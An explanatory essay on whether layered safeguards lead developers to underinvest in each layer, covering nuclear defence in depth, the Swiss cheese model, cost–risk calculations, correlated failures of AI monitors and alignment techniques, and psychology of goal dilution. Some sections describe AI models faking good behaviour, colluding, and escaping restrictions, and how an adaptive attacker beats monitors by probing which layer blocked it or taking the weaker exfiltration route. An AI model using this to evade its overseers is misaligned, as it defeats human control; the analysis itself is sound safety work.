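# Whether Layered Safeguards Reduce Investment in Each Safeguard

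## What layered safeguards are and what reduced investment means

Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards, or layers, against a serious harm, so that the harm occurs only if more than one of them fails. A layer is any measure that can prevent or limit the harm, such as an automatic shutdown in a reactor or a filter on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Nuclear plants, airlines and computer networks rely on defence in depth, and developers of advanced AI have adopted it more recently.

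Every layer takes money and effort to build and maintain. When an operator adds a new layer, the older ones seem less critical, so the operator may put less money or effort into them, or hold them to looser standards, than it otherwise would. This could be a sensible use of scarce resources, or it could leave each layer weaker than the people relying on it think.

### Origins in nuclear safety

The term "defence in depth" comes from warfare. *Defense in Depth*, a historical note from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, traces the strategy to the First World War. The French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches to stop an enemy from breaking through the front. A longer history, *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), identifies an early civilian version in a March 1956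 letter from the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission to a member of Congress. The letter described lines of defence: recognising every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, designing and running the reactor so that such accidents are very improbable, and protecting the public by containment and isolation if one happens. Drouin and colleagues explain the engineering idea with a ship, which is less likely to lose all power with four reasonably reliable engines than with one, no matter how much effort goes into perfecting the one.

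In 1969 an internal study group reporting to the Atomic Energy Commission endorsed defence in depth but wanted the greatest emphasis on the first line of defence, which is to design, build and test a plant so that it behaves predictably. Ten years later, after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, an NRC task force stressed the limits of prevention, because unforeseen interactions and undetected shared faults can defeat any level of it. Drouin and colleagues report that from the mid-1990s regulators also used risk estimates to identify which protections they could relax and which they should strengthen. Deliberately relaxing one layer in light of the others is therefore an established part of nuclear regulation.

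The standard international account is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which an expert group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It has five levels:

- conservative design and high-quality construction, to prevent abnormal operation;
- control and surveillance systems, to detect failures and correct them;
- engineered safety systems, to handle the accidents that the designers foresaw;
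- accident management, to limit severe accidents beyond those;
- emergency response outside the plant, to reduce the harm from a large release.

The IAEA group treated the independence of the levels as a key element, because a failure at one should not spread to the next. Having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant while one is absent, and accident management "may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels". Yet the group accepted that where several independent levels exist, each component need only be moderately reliable, because testing can confirm moderate reliability. A few hundred tests will reveal the failure rate of a pump that fails once in a hundred starts, but ordinary testing cannot confirm that a pump fails only once in a million. The rules suggest that the experts thought plants would be tempted to use one level to excuse gaps in another,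 though they gave no figures for how often this happened. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends this account to small modular reactors.

### The Swiss cheese picture

Most people outside the nuclear industry know defence in depth through the Swiss cheese drawing. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, studied disasters in well-protected systems and concluded that they need several causes at once, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the drawing to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a row of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, proposed the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s.

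Reason (2000) gave the famous version in *Human error*, comparing each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier, such as understaffing or untrustworthy alarms. Latent conditions can lie dormant for years.

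Budget decisions can create latent conditions. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, observed that every organisation splits limited resources between production and safety, and that short-term conflicts tend to be settled in favour of production. Money spent on production has a fairly certain return and quick feedback, while the result of safety spending is mostly that nothing happens. Reason added that managers with a bad safety record often blame careless operators and cite the safety devices they have already installed as support. Pointing to existing safeguards in this way hinders the search for ones that would work. Reason drew these observations from accidents such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl, but he did not compare organisations with few layers against organisations with many, so they don't show how common the pattern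 is.

Larouzee and Le Coze recount criticisms of Reason's model. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson objected that it assumes the barriers are independent, and Sidney Dekker warned that this way of thinking leads practitioners to check each component and neglect the system as a whole. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that the model covers the whole organisation, including senior decision-makers, and that Reason meant it as a shared visual aid, not as a testable theory. More important for the question of investment, the drawing does not connect the size of the holes in one slice to the presence of other slices. If adding a slice leads people to neglect the others, the holes in those other slices will grow.

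### Adoption for AI, and an example

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes defence in depth for the most capable AI systems, an approach borrowed from nuclear safety and computer security. Ee and colleagues begin their case with a 1961 accident in which a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The break-up and the fall defeated three of its four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Ee and colleagues conclude that even a handful of layers can be too few. The accident also illustrates common-cause failure, in which several layers fail for the same reason.

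By late 2025 the approach had become common among developers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes layers that include training methods, filters and other controls added when a model goes into a product, and tools for tracking its use afterwards. Society's capacity to absorb harm and recover is a further layer beyond these technical measures.

A simpler arrangement will serve as the example from here on. A developer uses a capable AI model to write and run software inside the company, and wants to prevent it from damaging other computer systems or sending confidential data out. Three layers stand in the way:

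- Alignment training adjusts the model's behaviour during its development so that it does not attempt harmful actions.
- Containment restricts what the model can reach, for instance by running it on isolated machines with no internet connection and few permissions.
- Monitoring checks what the model does, and stops it or alerts staff when an action looks dangerous.

### Investment and strength

Investment in a layer means the money, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to it, plus the product performance that the developer gives up to make it stronger. Lost performance is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in a safety budget. For example, a monitor that halts the model at the slightest suspicion will interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If the developer makes the monitor less sensitive, it costs as much to run as before, but investment in it has fallen because the developer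 is giving up less performance. Developers face pressure to make such changes. Bengio and colleagues note a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and give the example of coding ability, which is valuable to customers but also useful for cyberattacks.

Standalone strength is how often a layer prevents the harm when the other layers are switched off or have failed. To measure it for monitoring, testers could disable containment on a disposable copy of the system, have a model without alignment training attempt forbidden actions, and count how many the monitor stops. If the monitor stops 80 out of 100, its standalone strength against those attempts is 80 per cent. The figure depends on the attempts, because a model that conceals what it is doing will get past a monitor more often than one following a clumsy script.

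Spending on a safeguard and its strength can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays $2 million a year for staff who read samples of the model's activity, and that they catch 70 of 100 test attempts. The next year, the developer replaces them with an automated monitor that costs $500,000 and catches 85, so the layer is stronger even though spending has dropped by three-quarters. Now suppose that a more capable model arrives, and the monitor catches only 60 even after the developer raises spending to $3 million. The layer is now weaker, although spending is six times as high. This second case is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that getting around AI safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. To compare a layer's strength fairly over time, a researcher has to hold the threat constant or at least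 say how it changed.

### The question as a counterfactual

Adding one safeguard reduces investment in another if the other would have received more without the addition. For example, suppose a developer adds containment. Let I₁ be the investment that monitoring receives afterward, and I₀ the investment it would have received over the same period without containment. The reduction caused by containment is I₀ − I₁. Company accounts can show I₁, but I₀ must be estimated, for instance from similar projects that lack containment.

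A change in a safeguard's budget therefore does not show whether the other layers reduced investment in it. Spending on monitoring may fall because a cheaper method became available, because the company cut all its spending, or because the new model is less dangerous. Spending can also rise by less than it otherwise would have. If it grows from $1 million to $1.2 million but would have reached $2 million without containment, then containment has reduced it by $800,000. And where a developer plans all three layers from the start, spending on a layer may begin low and stay there, so there is no cut for an outsider to notice. The same comparison with what would have happened without the other layers applies to standalone strength, which matters more because it is what prevents the harm.

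Adding a layer can lead to four different outcomes, and a single developer may show more than one of them at once.

- Efficient reallocation: after tests show that containment reliably blocks outside connections, the developer moves two engineers from monitoring those connections to a danger that no layer covers well, and overall risk falls.
- Complacency, meaning less effort than the actual risk warrants because people believe the existing protection is enough: the developer stops repairing known blind spots in the monitor because "containment will catch it", though nobody has tested whether it will.
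- Added protection spent on greater risk: the developer installs a better monitor, leaves the other layers as they were, and then gives the model access to systems that it had previously kept out of reach.
- No reduction, or an increase: monitoring uncovers a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had noticed, and the developer spends more on alignment training to correct it.

Efficient reallocation and complacency can look the same in a budget. They differ in whether the developer is right about how much risk remains, so evidence about spending has to come with evidence about testing. Greater risk-taking may not show up in the safety budget, because each layer keeps its funding and strength while the danger it guards against grows.

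### What advocates and critics expect

Advocates of layered safeguards, such as Bengio and colleagues, argue that current techniques for managing AI risk all have flaws, but that layers can compensate for one another's flaws and together offer much stronger protection. On this view, a developer adds a layer because it distrusts the others, and that distrust is no reason to neglect them.

Critics expect people to use each layer as an excuse for weakness in the others. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a forum post on AI safety, accepts the usual case for layering, including that further spending on any one layer tends to bring diminishing returns. But he worries that the central problem, making highly capable AI systems share their users' intentions, looks so hard that most researchers will avoid it and build many small, less consequential defences instead. He presents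 this as a possible psychological failure and gives no data for it. He also points out that a sufficiently capable attacker may overcome any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one very strong layer would be more useful.

Another commenter, zeshen, rejected the premise. In safety engineering, zeshen wrote, defence in depth means having a second barrier even when the first seems excellent. It doesn't justify weakening either barrier or replacing one good barrier with many poor ones. OscarD replied that resources are limited, so somebody must still choose between a few stronger layers and many weaker ones. Much of the disagreement depends on where the money for a new layer comes from. If the safety budget is fixed, spending on containment leaves less for training and monitoring, and the question is whether that trade is worthwhile. If containment is paid for with new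 funding, the older layers lose out only if the people in charge come to value them less or watch them less closely.

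## How one layer changes the value of strengthening another

If new funding pays for containment, monitoring need not lose any money, but the developer may still reasonably decide to spend less on it. A monitor prevents harm only when containment has failed, so a better monitor is worth less as containment becomes more reliable. The two layers are then substitutes, meaning that strengthening one lowers the value of strengthening the other. Layers can also be complements, meaning that strengthening one raises the value of strengthening the other. Whether they are substitutes or complements depends on how they combine to stop the harm.

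### The basic calculation

Let L be the cost of the harm, q₁ the probability that layer 1 fails when needed, and q₂ the same probability for layer 2. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely, both layers fail with probability q₁ × q₂. The expected loss, or the average loss over many such occasions, is then

L × q₁ × q₂

Lowering q₁ by Δ reduces the expected loss by L × q₂ × Δ. If a harm costs $1 billion and there is no second layer, q₂ is 1, and lowering q₁ by one percentage point saves $10 million on average. With a second layer that fails one time in ten, the same improvement saves $1 million.

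Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply this kind of product to three defences: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. They multiply the probabilities that each defence fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They note that lowering one of these probabilities by a fixed amount reduces the total risk more when the other defences are weak, whereas halving one always halves the total risk. Halving still removes less risk in absolute terms when the other defences are strong, because the total is already smaller.

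Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability the available money can halve the most times. More money may barely improve some defences. If a large asteroid strikes, for instance, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, a large enough budget is best split among all of them, because the easy improvements in each run out. Their analysis leaves out interactions between layers.

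### How much of the added protection survives

A developer that weighs costs against benefits will spend on layer 1 until a further dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar. How far it cuts back after gaining a second layer depends on how much each further dollar reduces layer 1's chance of failing. The examples below use invented figures in millions of dollars. The harm costs 1,000, x is the spending on layer 1, and the second layer is free and fails one time in ten.

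Suppose first that layer 1 fails with probability e^(−x), so that each extra million spent on it divides the failure probability by e, or about 2.72. The best spending satisfies 1,000 × q₂ × e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln(1,000 × q₂). Without a second layer, the developer spends 6.9 million and the risk is 0.001. With the second layer, it spends 4.6 million, layer 1 fails once in a hundred times, and the risk is still 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The whole benefit of the second layer goes to the developer as lower spending on layer 1, and the public is exactly as safe as before.

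Now suppose that layer 1 fails with probability 1/(1+x). The best spending on layer 1 is then √(1,000 × q₂) − 1. Adding the second layer lowers this spending from 30.6 to 9 and the risk from 0.032 to 0.01. If the developer had kept spending 30.6, the risk would have fallen to 0.0032.

| Layer 1 fails with probability | Second layer | Best spending on layer 1 | Total risk | Total risk with spending unchanged |
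|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−x) | none | 6.9 | 0.001 | – |
| e^(−x) | free, fails 1 in 10 | 4.6 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1/(1+x) | none | 30.6 | 0.032 | – |
| 1/(1+x) | free, fails 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.0032 |

The results differ because the next million removes a different share of the remaining risk under each formula. With e^(−x) that share is constant at any level of spending, so the developer stops spending at the same total risk in every case, and a free layer only lets it reach that level for less money. With 1/(1+x) the share shrinks as spending grows, from about 9 per cent at 9 million to about 3 per cent at 30.6 million. As the developer cuts back, the next million would remove a larger share of the risk, so it stops cutting before it has given up all the added protection.

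Some safeguards have the reverse pattern, where money achieves little until it reaches a certain scale, as perhaps with a monitoring team too small to cover nights and weekends. If layer 1 fails with probability e^(−x²), each further million removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before. The free layer then cuts the developer's best spending from 2.95 million to 2.49 million, and total risk rises slightly, from 0.00017 to 0.00020. The developer is still better off, because its spending and expected loss together are lower than before.

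These cuts can be efficient. In the e^(−x) case, keeping the extra 2.3 in layer 1 would have reduced the expected loss by only 0.9. A developer that pays for both layers can also be much better off. If each layer fails with probability 1/(1+x), the developer does best by spending 9 on each. This cuts layer 1's budget by more than two-thirds and total spending from 30.6 to 18, but the risk still falls from 0.032 to 0.01.

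That conclusion depends on L including everyone's losses. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the harm and the developer ignores their share, it will act as if L were 100. In the e^(−x) case, it will then accept a risk of 0.01, which is ten times too high, with or without the free layer. A very strong second layer can also make the first unnecessary. If the free layer fails only once in a thousand times, the best spending on layer 1 in the e^(−x) case is zero, which leaves the developer relying on the free layer alone.

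The calculation also requires the developer to judge each layer's usefulness correctly, which is harder when several layers serve the same goal. A developer that aims for a fixed total risk will give up all the added protection, regardless of the shape of returns.

### When layers fail together

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. OscarD gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. A power cut disables all of them, however reliable each is on its own.

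In the e^(−x) case, the developer believes that layer 2 fails one time in ten, so it spends 4.6 on layer 1, which then fails once in a hundred. But if layer 2 actually fails half the time when layer 1 does, because the same situations defeat both, the true risk is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, five times the risk with one well-funded layer. The developer's spending and expected loss then add up to 9.6, compared with 7.9 when it had only one layer. If it had known about the overlap, it would have spent 6.2 on layer 1 and kept the risk at 0.001.

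The developer could make this mistake even after careful testing. If testers switch layer 1 off and run every kind of attempt against layer 2, they may correctly find that layer 2 misses 10 per cent. The developer also needs to know how often layer 2 misses the attempts that get past layer 1. Testers can measure layer 2's standalone strength on either set of attempts, but the results will differ when the two layers' failures overlap.

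Engineers often represent the problem with a separate term for common causes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, uses the symbol q_cc for the probability that a single cause defeats both barriers. If q₁ and q₂ are the failure probabilities when no such cause is present, the chance that both barriers fail is

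q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

With q₁ at 0.01 and q₂ at 0.1, a common cause that disables both layers four times in a thousand raises the risk from 0.001 to about 0.005. Spending more on layer 1 barely helps, because it can reduce only the 0.001 that comes from the layers failing independently. The better investment is to make the layers less alike, for instance by giving them different power sources or having them measure different physical quantities.

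Software has the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found that many failures coincided.

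Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for safeguards close to the monitoring layer of the running example. These were gates that check an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, before it runs. One gate was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 560 actions that they should have blocked:

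- Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent would together have missed 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent. They missed 5.2 per cent, so when one judge failed, the other failed about half the time.
- One judge and the pattern rules, which alone missed 13.4 per cent, would together have missed 1.4 per cent if their errors were independent. They missed 1.3 per cent.

The worked example's assumption that layer 2 fails half the time is therefore realistic for two similar AI monitors. Yang could not establish why the judges' errors coincided. Some cases are hard for any judge, and this explained 32 to 62 per cent of the overlap, depending on the method.

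Yang also compared how well a gate performed alone with what it added to the others. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth. But when placed behind three judges, the improved rule layer caught exactly the same actions the judges had missed as the old one did. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86 per cent of the actions on its own, still caught a few that three judges had let through. A developer that allocates its budget by each layer's separate score could therefore pay for improvements that add no protection. However, the study is a single-author preprint, and the rules and the judges overlapped much more on an outside set of actions that were difficult for every gate.

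### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Developers can also combine several alignment training techniques in the hope that when one fails, another will work. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far that hope is justified. They begin by comparing one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the risk that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail together, the risk is 0.1, ten times the risk with the single technique.

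Dung and Mai then examined seven techniques:

- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer;
- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating according to written principles;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
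- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the results.

They judged each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it. The table below regroups their ratings by condition.

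| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | debate |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
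| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehaviour | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | all except Scientist AI | – |

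Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share nearly all their weaknesses, since all three fit into the usual way of training large models and rely on someone judging the output. They are also cheap. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few of these weaknesses, but using either would require a developer to spend a great deal of money or accept a large loss in performance. A company that adds the cheapest layers first will therefore tend to end up with safeguards that fail together. Dung and Mai recommend that research often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but in the same situations as the rest. They single out debate combined with representation engineering, because each lacks most of the other's weaknesses.

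These ratings are the judgements of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory. The ratings are not always consistent with their discussion. For example, they describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but their table rates it as prone to neither. The ratings also don't measure how correlated failures are, because two techniques that are both at risk from sudden jumps in capability may still fail at different jumps. Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their comparison, so their results concern overlap inside the alignment-training layer and don't show whether that layer fails together with containment or monitoring.

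### When one layer makes another more valuable

In all the cases so far, either layer could stop the harm by itself. Other safeguards work only as a pair. A monitor that detects a dangerous action does no good unless the order to stop arrives in time and works. Let d(x) be the chance that the monitor detects the action when the developer spends x on it, and r the chance that the stop order then succeeds. If nothing else protects against the harm, the expected loss is

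L × (1 − r × d(x))

Raising the chance of detection by a small amount Δ now saves L × r × Δ. The saving grows with r, the reliability of the stop order, so a more reliable stop order makes a better monitor more valuable, and the two are complements. If stop orders never work, even a perfect monitor prevents no loss.

Suppose again that L is 1,000, and that the monitor misses with probability 1/(1+x). If stop orders work half the time, the best amount to spend on the monitor is 21.4, and the risk is 0.52. If they work nine times in ten, the best amount is 29, and the risk is 0.13. On this account, a developer that improves its emergency shutdown and then cuts its monitoring would be making a mistake, unless the monitoring budget was too high to begin with.

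One safeguard can be both a substitute for another and a complement to it. Containment blocks some harmful actions outright, which leaves less for the monitor to catch. It may also slow a model down, which gives staff more time to respond to the actions that get through. OscarD similarly points out that a layer unlikely to stop an attacker may still delay or reveal the attack, giving the other defences more time. If q₂ is the share of harmful actions that get past containment, the value of better detection is proportional to q₂ × r.

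Suppose that without containment every action gets through and stop orders arrive in time for 30 per cent of them, so q₂ × r is 0.3. If a containment system blocks half the actions and lets stop orders arrive in time for 90 per cent of the rest, the product rises to 0.45, and monitoring becomes 50 per cent more valuable. If containment instead blocks nine actions in ten, with the same effect on timing, the product falls to 0.09, and monitoring is less valuable than it was without containment. General rules about layers can't determine which effect is larger, so the developer has to measure how much containment blocks and how much time it adds.

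### Preventing a loss and limiting its size

Economists have studied a similar choice in insurance. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to deal with a risk besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, and self-insurance makes the loss smaller if it occurs. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) applies the distinction to health. Exercise and a careful diet are self-protection. Watching for early signs of serious illness is self-insurance, because prompt treatment makes the illness less severe.

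Ehrlich and Yin show that self-protection and self-insurance are substitutes when the amount of purchased insurance is fixed. If preventing illness becomes easier, a person does more of it and then has less reason to prepare for being ill. The same holds in the other direction, since reducing L in the product L × q₁ × q₂ lowers the value of reducing q₁. Suppose the developer in the one-layer e^(−x) case keeps offline backups that cut the cost of an accident from 1,000 to 500. Its best spending on prevention falls from 6.9 to 6.2, and the risk of an accident doubles from 0.001 to 0.002. The expected loss stays the same because each accident costs half as much.

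Ehrlich and Yin argue that bought insurance and self-protection can be complements when insurers monitor people's precautions and reward them with lower premiums. A driver whose insurer charges less for safe driving, for example, has an added reason to drive safely. They think this is unlikely for ordinary health policies, which base premiums on the average risk of a whole community. They also show that if people can protect themselves cheaply enough, some will rationally go without insurance. A developer could borrow the insurer's method by giving a team stronger containment, and the wider permissions that come with it, only if the team's monitor passes a test. Offering containment on those terms would give the team a reason to keep its monitor strong.

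Briys, Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1991), in *Reliability of Risk Management*, found that bought insurance and self-insurance are not always substitutes if the protective measures may fail. Someone who installs sprinklers may want more insurance, because if the sprinklers fail in a fire, they lose the house as well as the price of the sprinklers. AI safeguards are also unreliable, but the insurance models concern how a cautious person spreads money between good and bad outcomes, and no insurance payment can undo a catastrophe. The models are therefore better evidence that safeguards can be either substitutes or complements than evidence of which they are for AI.

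### Attackers who adapt

A hostile person looks for cases in which both layers fail, and an AI model trying to escape its restrictions might do the same. Against such an opponent, q₁ and q₂ are no longer fixed failure rates, as they could be for equipment such as a reactor pump. Yang therefore warns that the low joint miss rate of the rules and the judge offers no assurance against an attack aimed at the actions that both let through.

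If each attempt has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of beating both layers, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A monitor that detects the attempts and cuts the attacker off after ten reduces that chance to about 1 per cent. In this case, detection protects mainly by limiting the number of attempts, even if it stops few of them directly.

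The value of strengthening a layer also depends on whether an attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt. If layer 1 fails once in a hundred attempts and layer 2 fails once in ten, an attacker who sees only that an attempt failed needs 1,000 tries on average to beat both. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked the attempt can work on each separately, using about 100 tries on layer 1 and 10 on layer 2, for a total of 110, and then combine the two tricks if they are compatible. Halving the failure rate of layer 1 adds 1,000 tries for the first attacker but only 100 for the second. Hiding which layer blocked an attempt may therefore add more protection than a large improvement in either layer.

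Attackers can also go around a safeguard. Suppose a model could leak confidential data through a network connection or through files that staff carry to other machines, and a different safeguard guards each route. An attacker who knows the defences will take the weaker route, so strengthening the better-guarded one achieves nothing until the developer has strengthened the other. Many safeguards that look like successive layers on a diagram may guard separate routes in this way. For those, the strength of one safeguard is a reason to spend more on the other, not less.

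## How having several means lowers the perceived usefulness of each

The calculations so far assume that a developer judges each layer's usefulness correctly. Psychological experiments give some reason to doubt this, because people tend to rate a way of reaching a goal as less effective when they know of others. If the people in charge of AI safeguards do the same, adding containment could lower their opinion of monitoring even though the monitor stops as many test attempts as before.

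### Goals and means as linked ideas

The experiments are based on goal-systems theory, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues set out in 2002. Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Counterfinality* that the theory treats goals and means as ideas in memory, linked by associations. A means is anything a person can use or do to reach a goal, such as a product, an activity or a friend's help. The more strongly people associate a means with a goal, the more useful they think it is for reaching it.

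Goals and means can be connected in several ways:

- In equifinality, several means serve one goal. Alignment training, containment and monitoring all serve the goal of preventing the model from doing damage.
- In multifinality, one means serves several goals, like a mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth.
- In counterfinality, a means serves one goal and harms another, like chocolate for someone who enjoys food but is on a diet.

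Memory researchers have found that each link to an idea weakens as the idea gains more links, which they call the fan effect. Goal-systems theorists add a constant-sum principle, which holds that an idea's links share a fixed amount of associative strength. Suppose a goal has 12 units of strength, divided equally among its means. A single means gets all 12, two means get 6 each, and three get 4 each. If people divide the strength equally, the biggest drop, from 12 units to 6, comes when a second means is added. The theory also allows unequal shares, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.

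Psychologists use the word "dilution" for two effects that make a means seem less useful for a goal. The more-goals effect occurs when the means also serves other goals, and the more-means effect occurs when other means serve the same goal. Adding a safeguard creates the conditions for the more-means effect.

### Adding goals to one means

Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski demonstrated the more-goals effect in 2007. Schumpe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang's team asked people to list things they could accomplish in a library. Participants who also had to list two goals they could not accomplish there rated going to the library as more useful than the other participants did. In another experiment, strengthening the link between a means and an added goal made the means seem less useful for the original goal.

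In a third experiment, participants rated tomatoes 12 per cent more effective at preventing cancer when they read only about that benefit than when they also read that tomatoes prevent an eye disease. This figure comes second-hand from the blog of HubSpot, a marketing software company, so it only roughly indicates the size of the effect.

A rating like this may come from a sensible rule of thumb. Tools built for two purposes often do each job less well than specialised ones, and people may extend that experience to tomatoes, where it doesn't apply. However, researchers found no support for the effect when they varied how many goals people had in mind while rating their romantic partners.

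### Adding means to one goal

Bélanger, Schori Eyal and colleagues (2015), in *The “more is less” effect in equifinal structures*, tested the more-means effect in six studies:

- Study 1 presented people with additional means to a goal, and this lowered their ratings of how effective the means were.
- In Study 2, participants thought of several means themselves, and their ratings fell in the same way.
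- Study 3 compared similar means with distinct ones. The ratings fell further when the means seemed distinct.
- In Study 4, strengthening the association between one means and the goal weakened the associations of the other means, which then seemed less effective.
- Study 5 found that dilution influenced which means people selected and how much they engaged with it.
- In Study 6, additional means lowered perceived effectiveness, and this in turn lowered people's intrinsic motivation, meaning their wish to pursue the means for its own sake.

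Studies 5 and 6 are the most relevant to investment because they connect the lower ratings to choice and motivation. They suggest that when people see a safeguard as less useful, they also tend to put less effort into it, which the ratings alone would not show.

People could also have a good reason to lower their ratings. If a doctor prescribes three drugs for one illness, the patient may suspect that none of them works very well. Likewise, if an AI company adds containment to monitoring, outsiders could infer that monitoring worked less well than the company had hoped. This explanation fits Study 1, where the experimenters supplied the extra means, better than Study 2, where participants came up with the means themselves and so learned nothing from anyone else's choice.

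The result of Study 3 may have occurred because people treat similar means as versions of one thing. Running and dieting compete as ways to get fit far more than two brands of running shoe do. Etkin (2023), in *Variety among Means*, observes that researchers studying goals have mostly looked at the number of means and paid less attention to how much they vary. She reviews work showing that variety, whether actual or only perceived, affects motivation and people's expectations of success. The way a company describes its safeguards could therefore affect how strongly they dilute one another, even if the safeguards stay the same.

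The more-means effect may also have limits. *Diluting Identity*, a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, treats social groups as means to people's goals. In two studies, thinking of several groups that served the same goal weakened people's identification with each one. In a further study, this happened for minority groups but not for majority groups. If safeguards followed a similar pattern, adding layers would lower the perceived usefulness of some safeguards more than others, though the dissertation gives no way to predict which.

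### Commitment to the goal and commitment to the means

A person can care more about a goal while caring less about each way of reaching it. *How many roads lead to Rome?* (Kruglanski, Pierro and Sheveland, 2011) reports four studies that measured commitment to the goal and commitment to the means separately. Participants listed means to two of their work goals in the first study and people who could help them reach their goals in the second. The other two studies were experiments that varied the number of means. In all four, people with more means were more committed to the goal and less committed to the means.

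The experiments matter because the results of the listing studies could reflect that people who care a lot about a goal think of more ways to reach it. Kruglanski and colleagues also found that people with more means thought they were more likely to reach the goal and considered it more important. These two beliefs statistically accounted for the link between the number of means and commitment.

When people gain another means to a goal, they seem to become more hopeful about the goal as a whole but somewhat less attached to each means. The constant-sum principle therefore can't be about confidence. If it were, adding a means would only redistribute people's confidence, and their overall expectation of success would stay the same.

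Total effort could rise or fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineering group spends 10 hours a week on its only safeguard. After two more safeguards are added, the group becomes more committed to safety and so spends 15 hours a week on it, 5 on each safeguard. Total time spent on safety has risen by 50%, but time spent on the original safeguard has halved. A survey measuring only how much staff care about safety would show an improvement.

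### Early and late in a pursuit

Having several means can also help or hinder pursuit of the overall goal, depending on how much progress a person has made. Szu-chi Huang and Ying Zhang studied this in 2013, and Lee (2013) describes one of their field experiments for Stanford's business school. Customers at a coffee shop were invited to join a loyalty programme that offered a free coffee for 12 stamps. Some began with six stamps and others with none. In their invitations, half of each group were told they could earn stamps by buying coffee, tea or any other drink, while the rest were told only to buy a drink.

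| Stamps at the start | Joined when told of one way to earn stamps | Joined when told of several ways |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21.6% | 37.5% |
| six of 12 | 40% | 26.5% |

Any drink earned a stamp under either wording, so the invitations differed only in how they described the means. According to Huang, beginners wonder whether they can reach the goal, and having several means reassures them, while people close to the end want to finish quickly, and a choice of means makes them stop and think.

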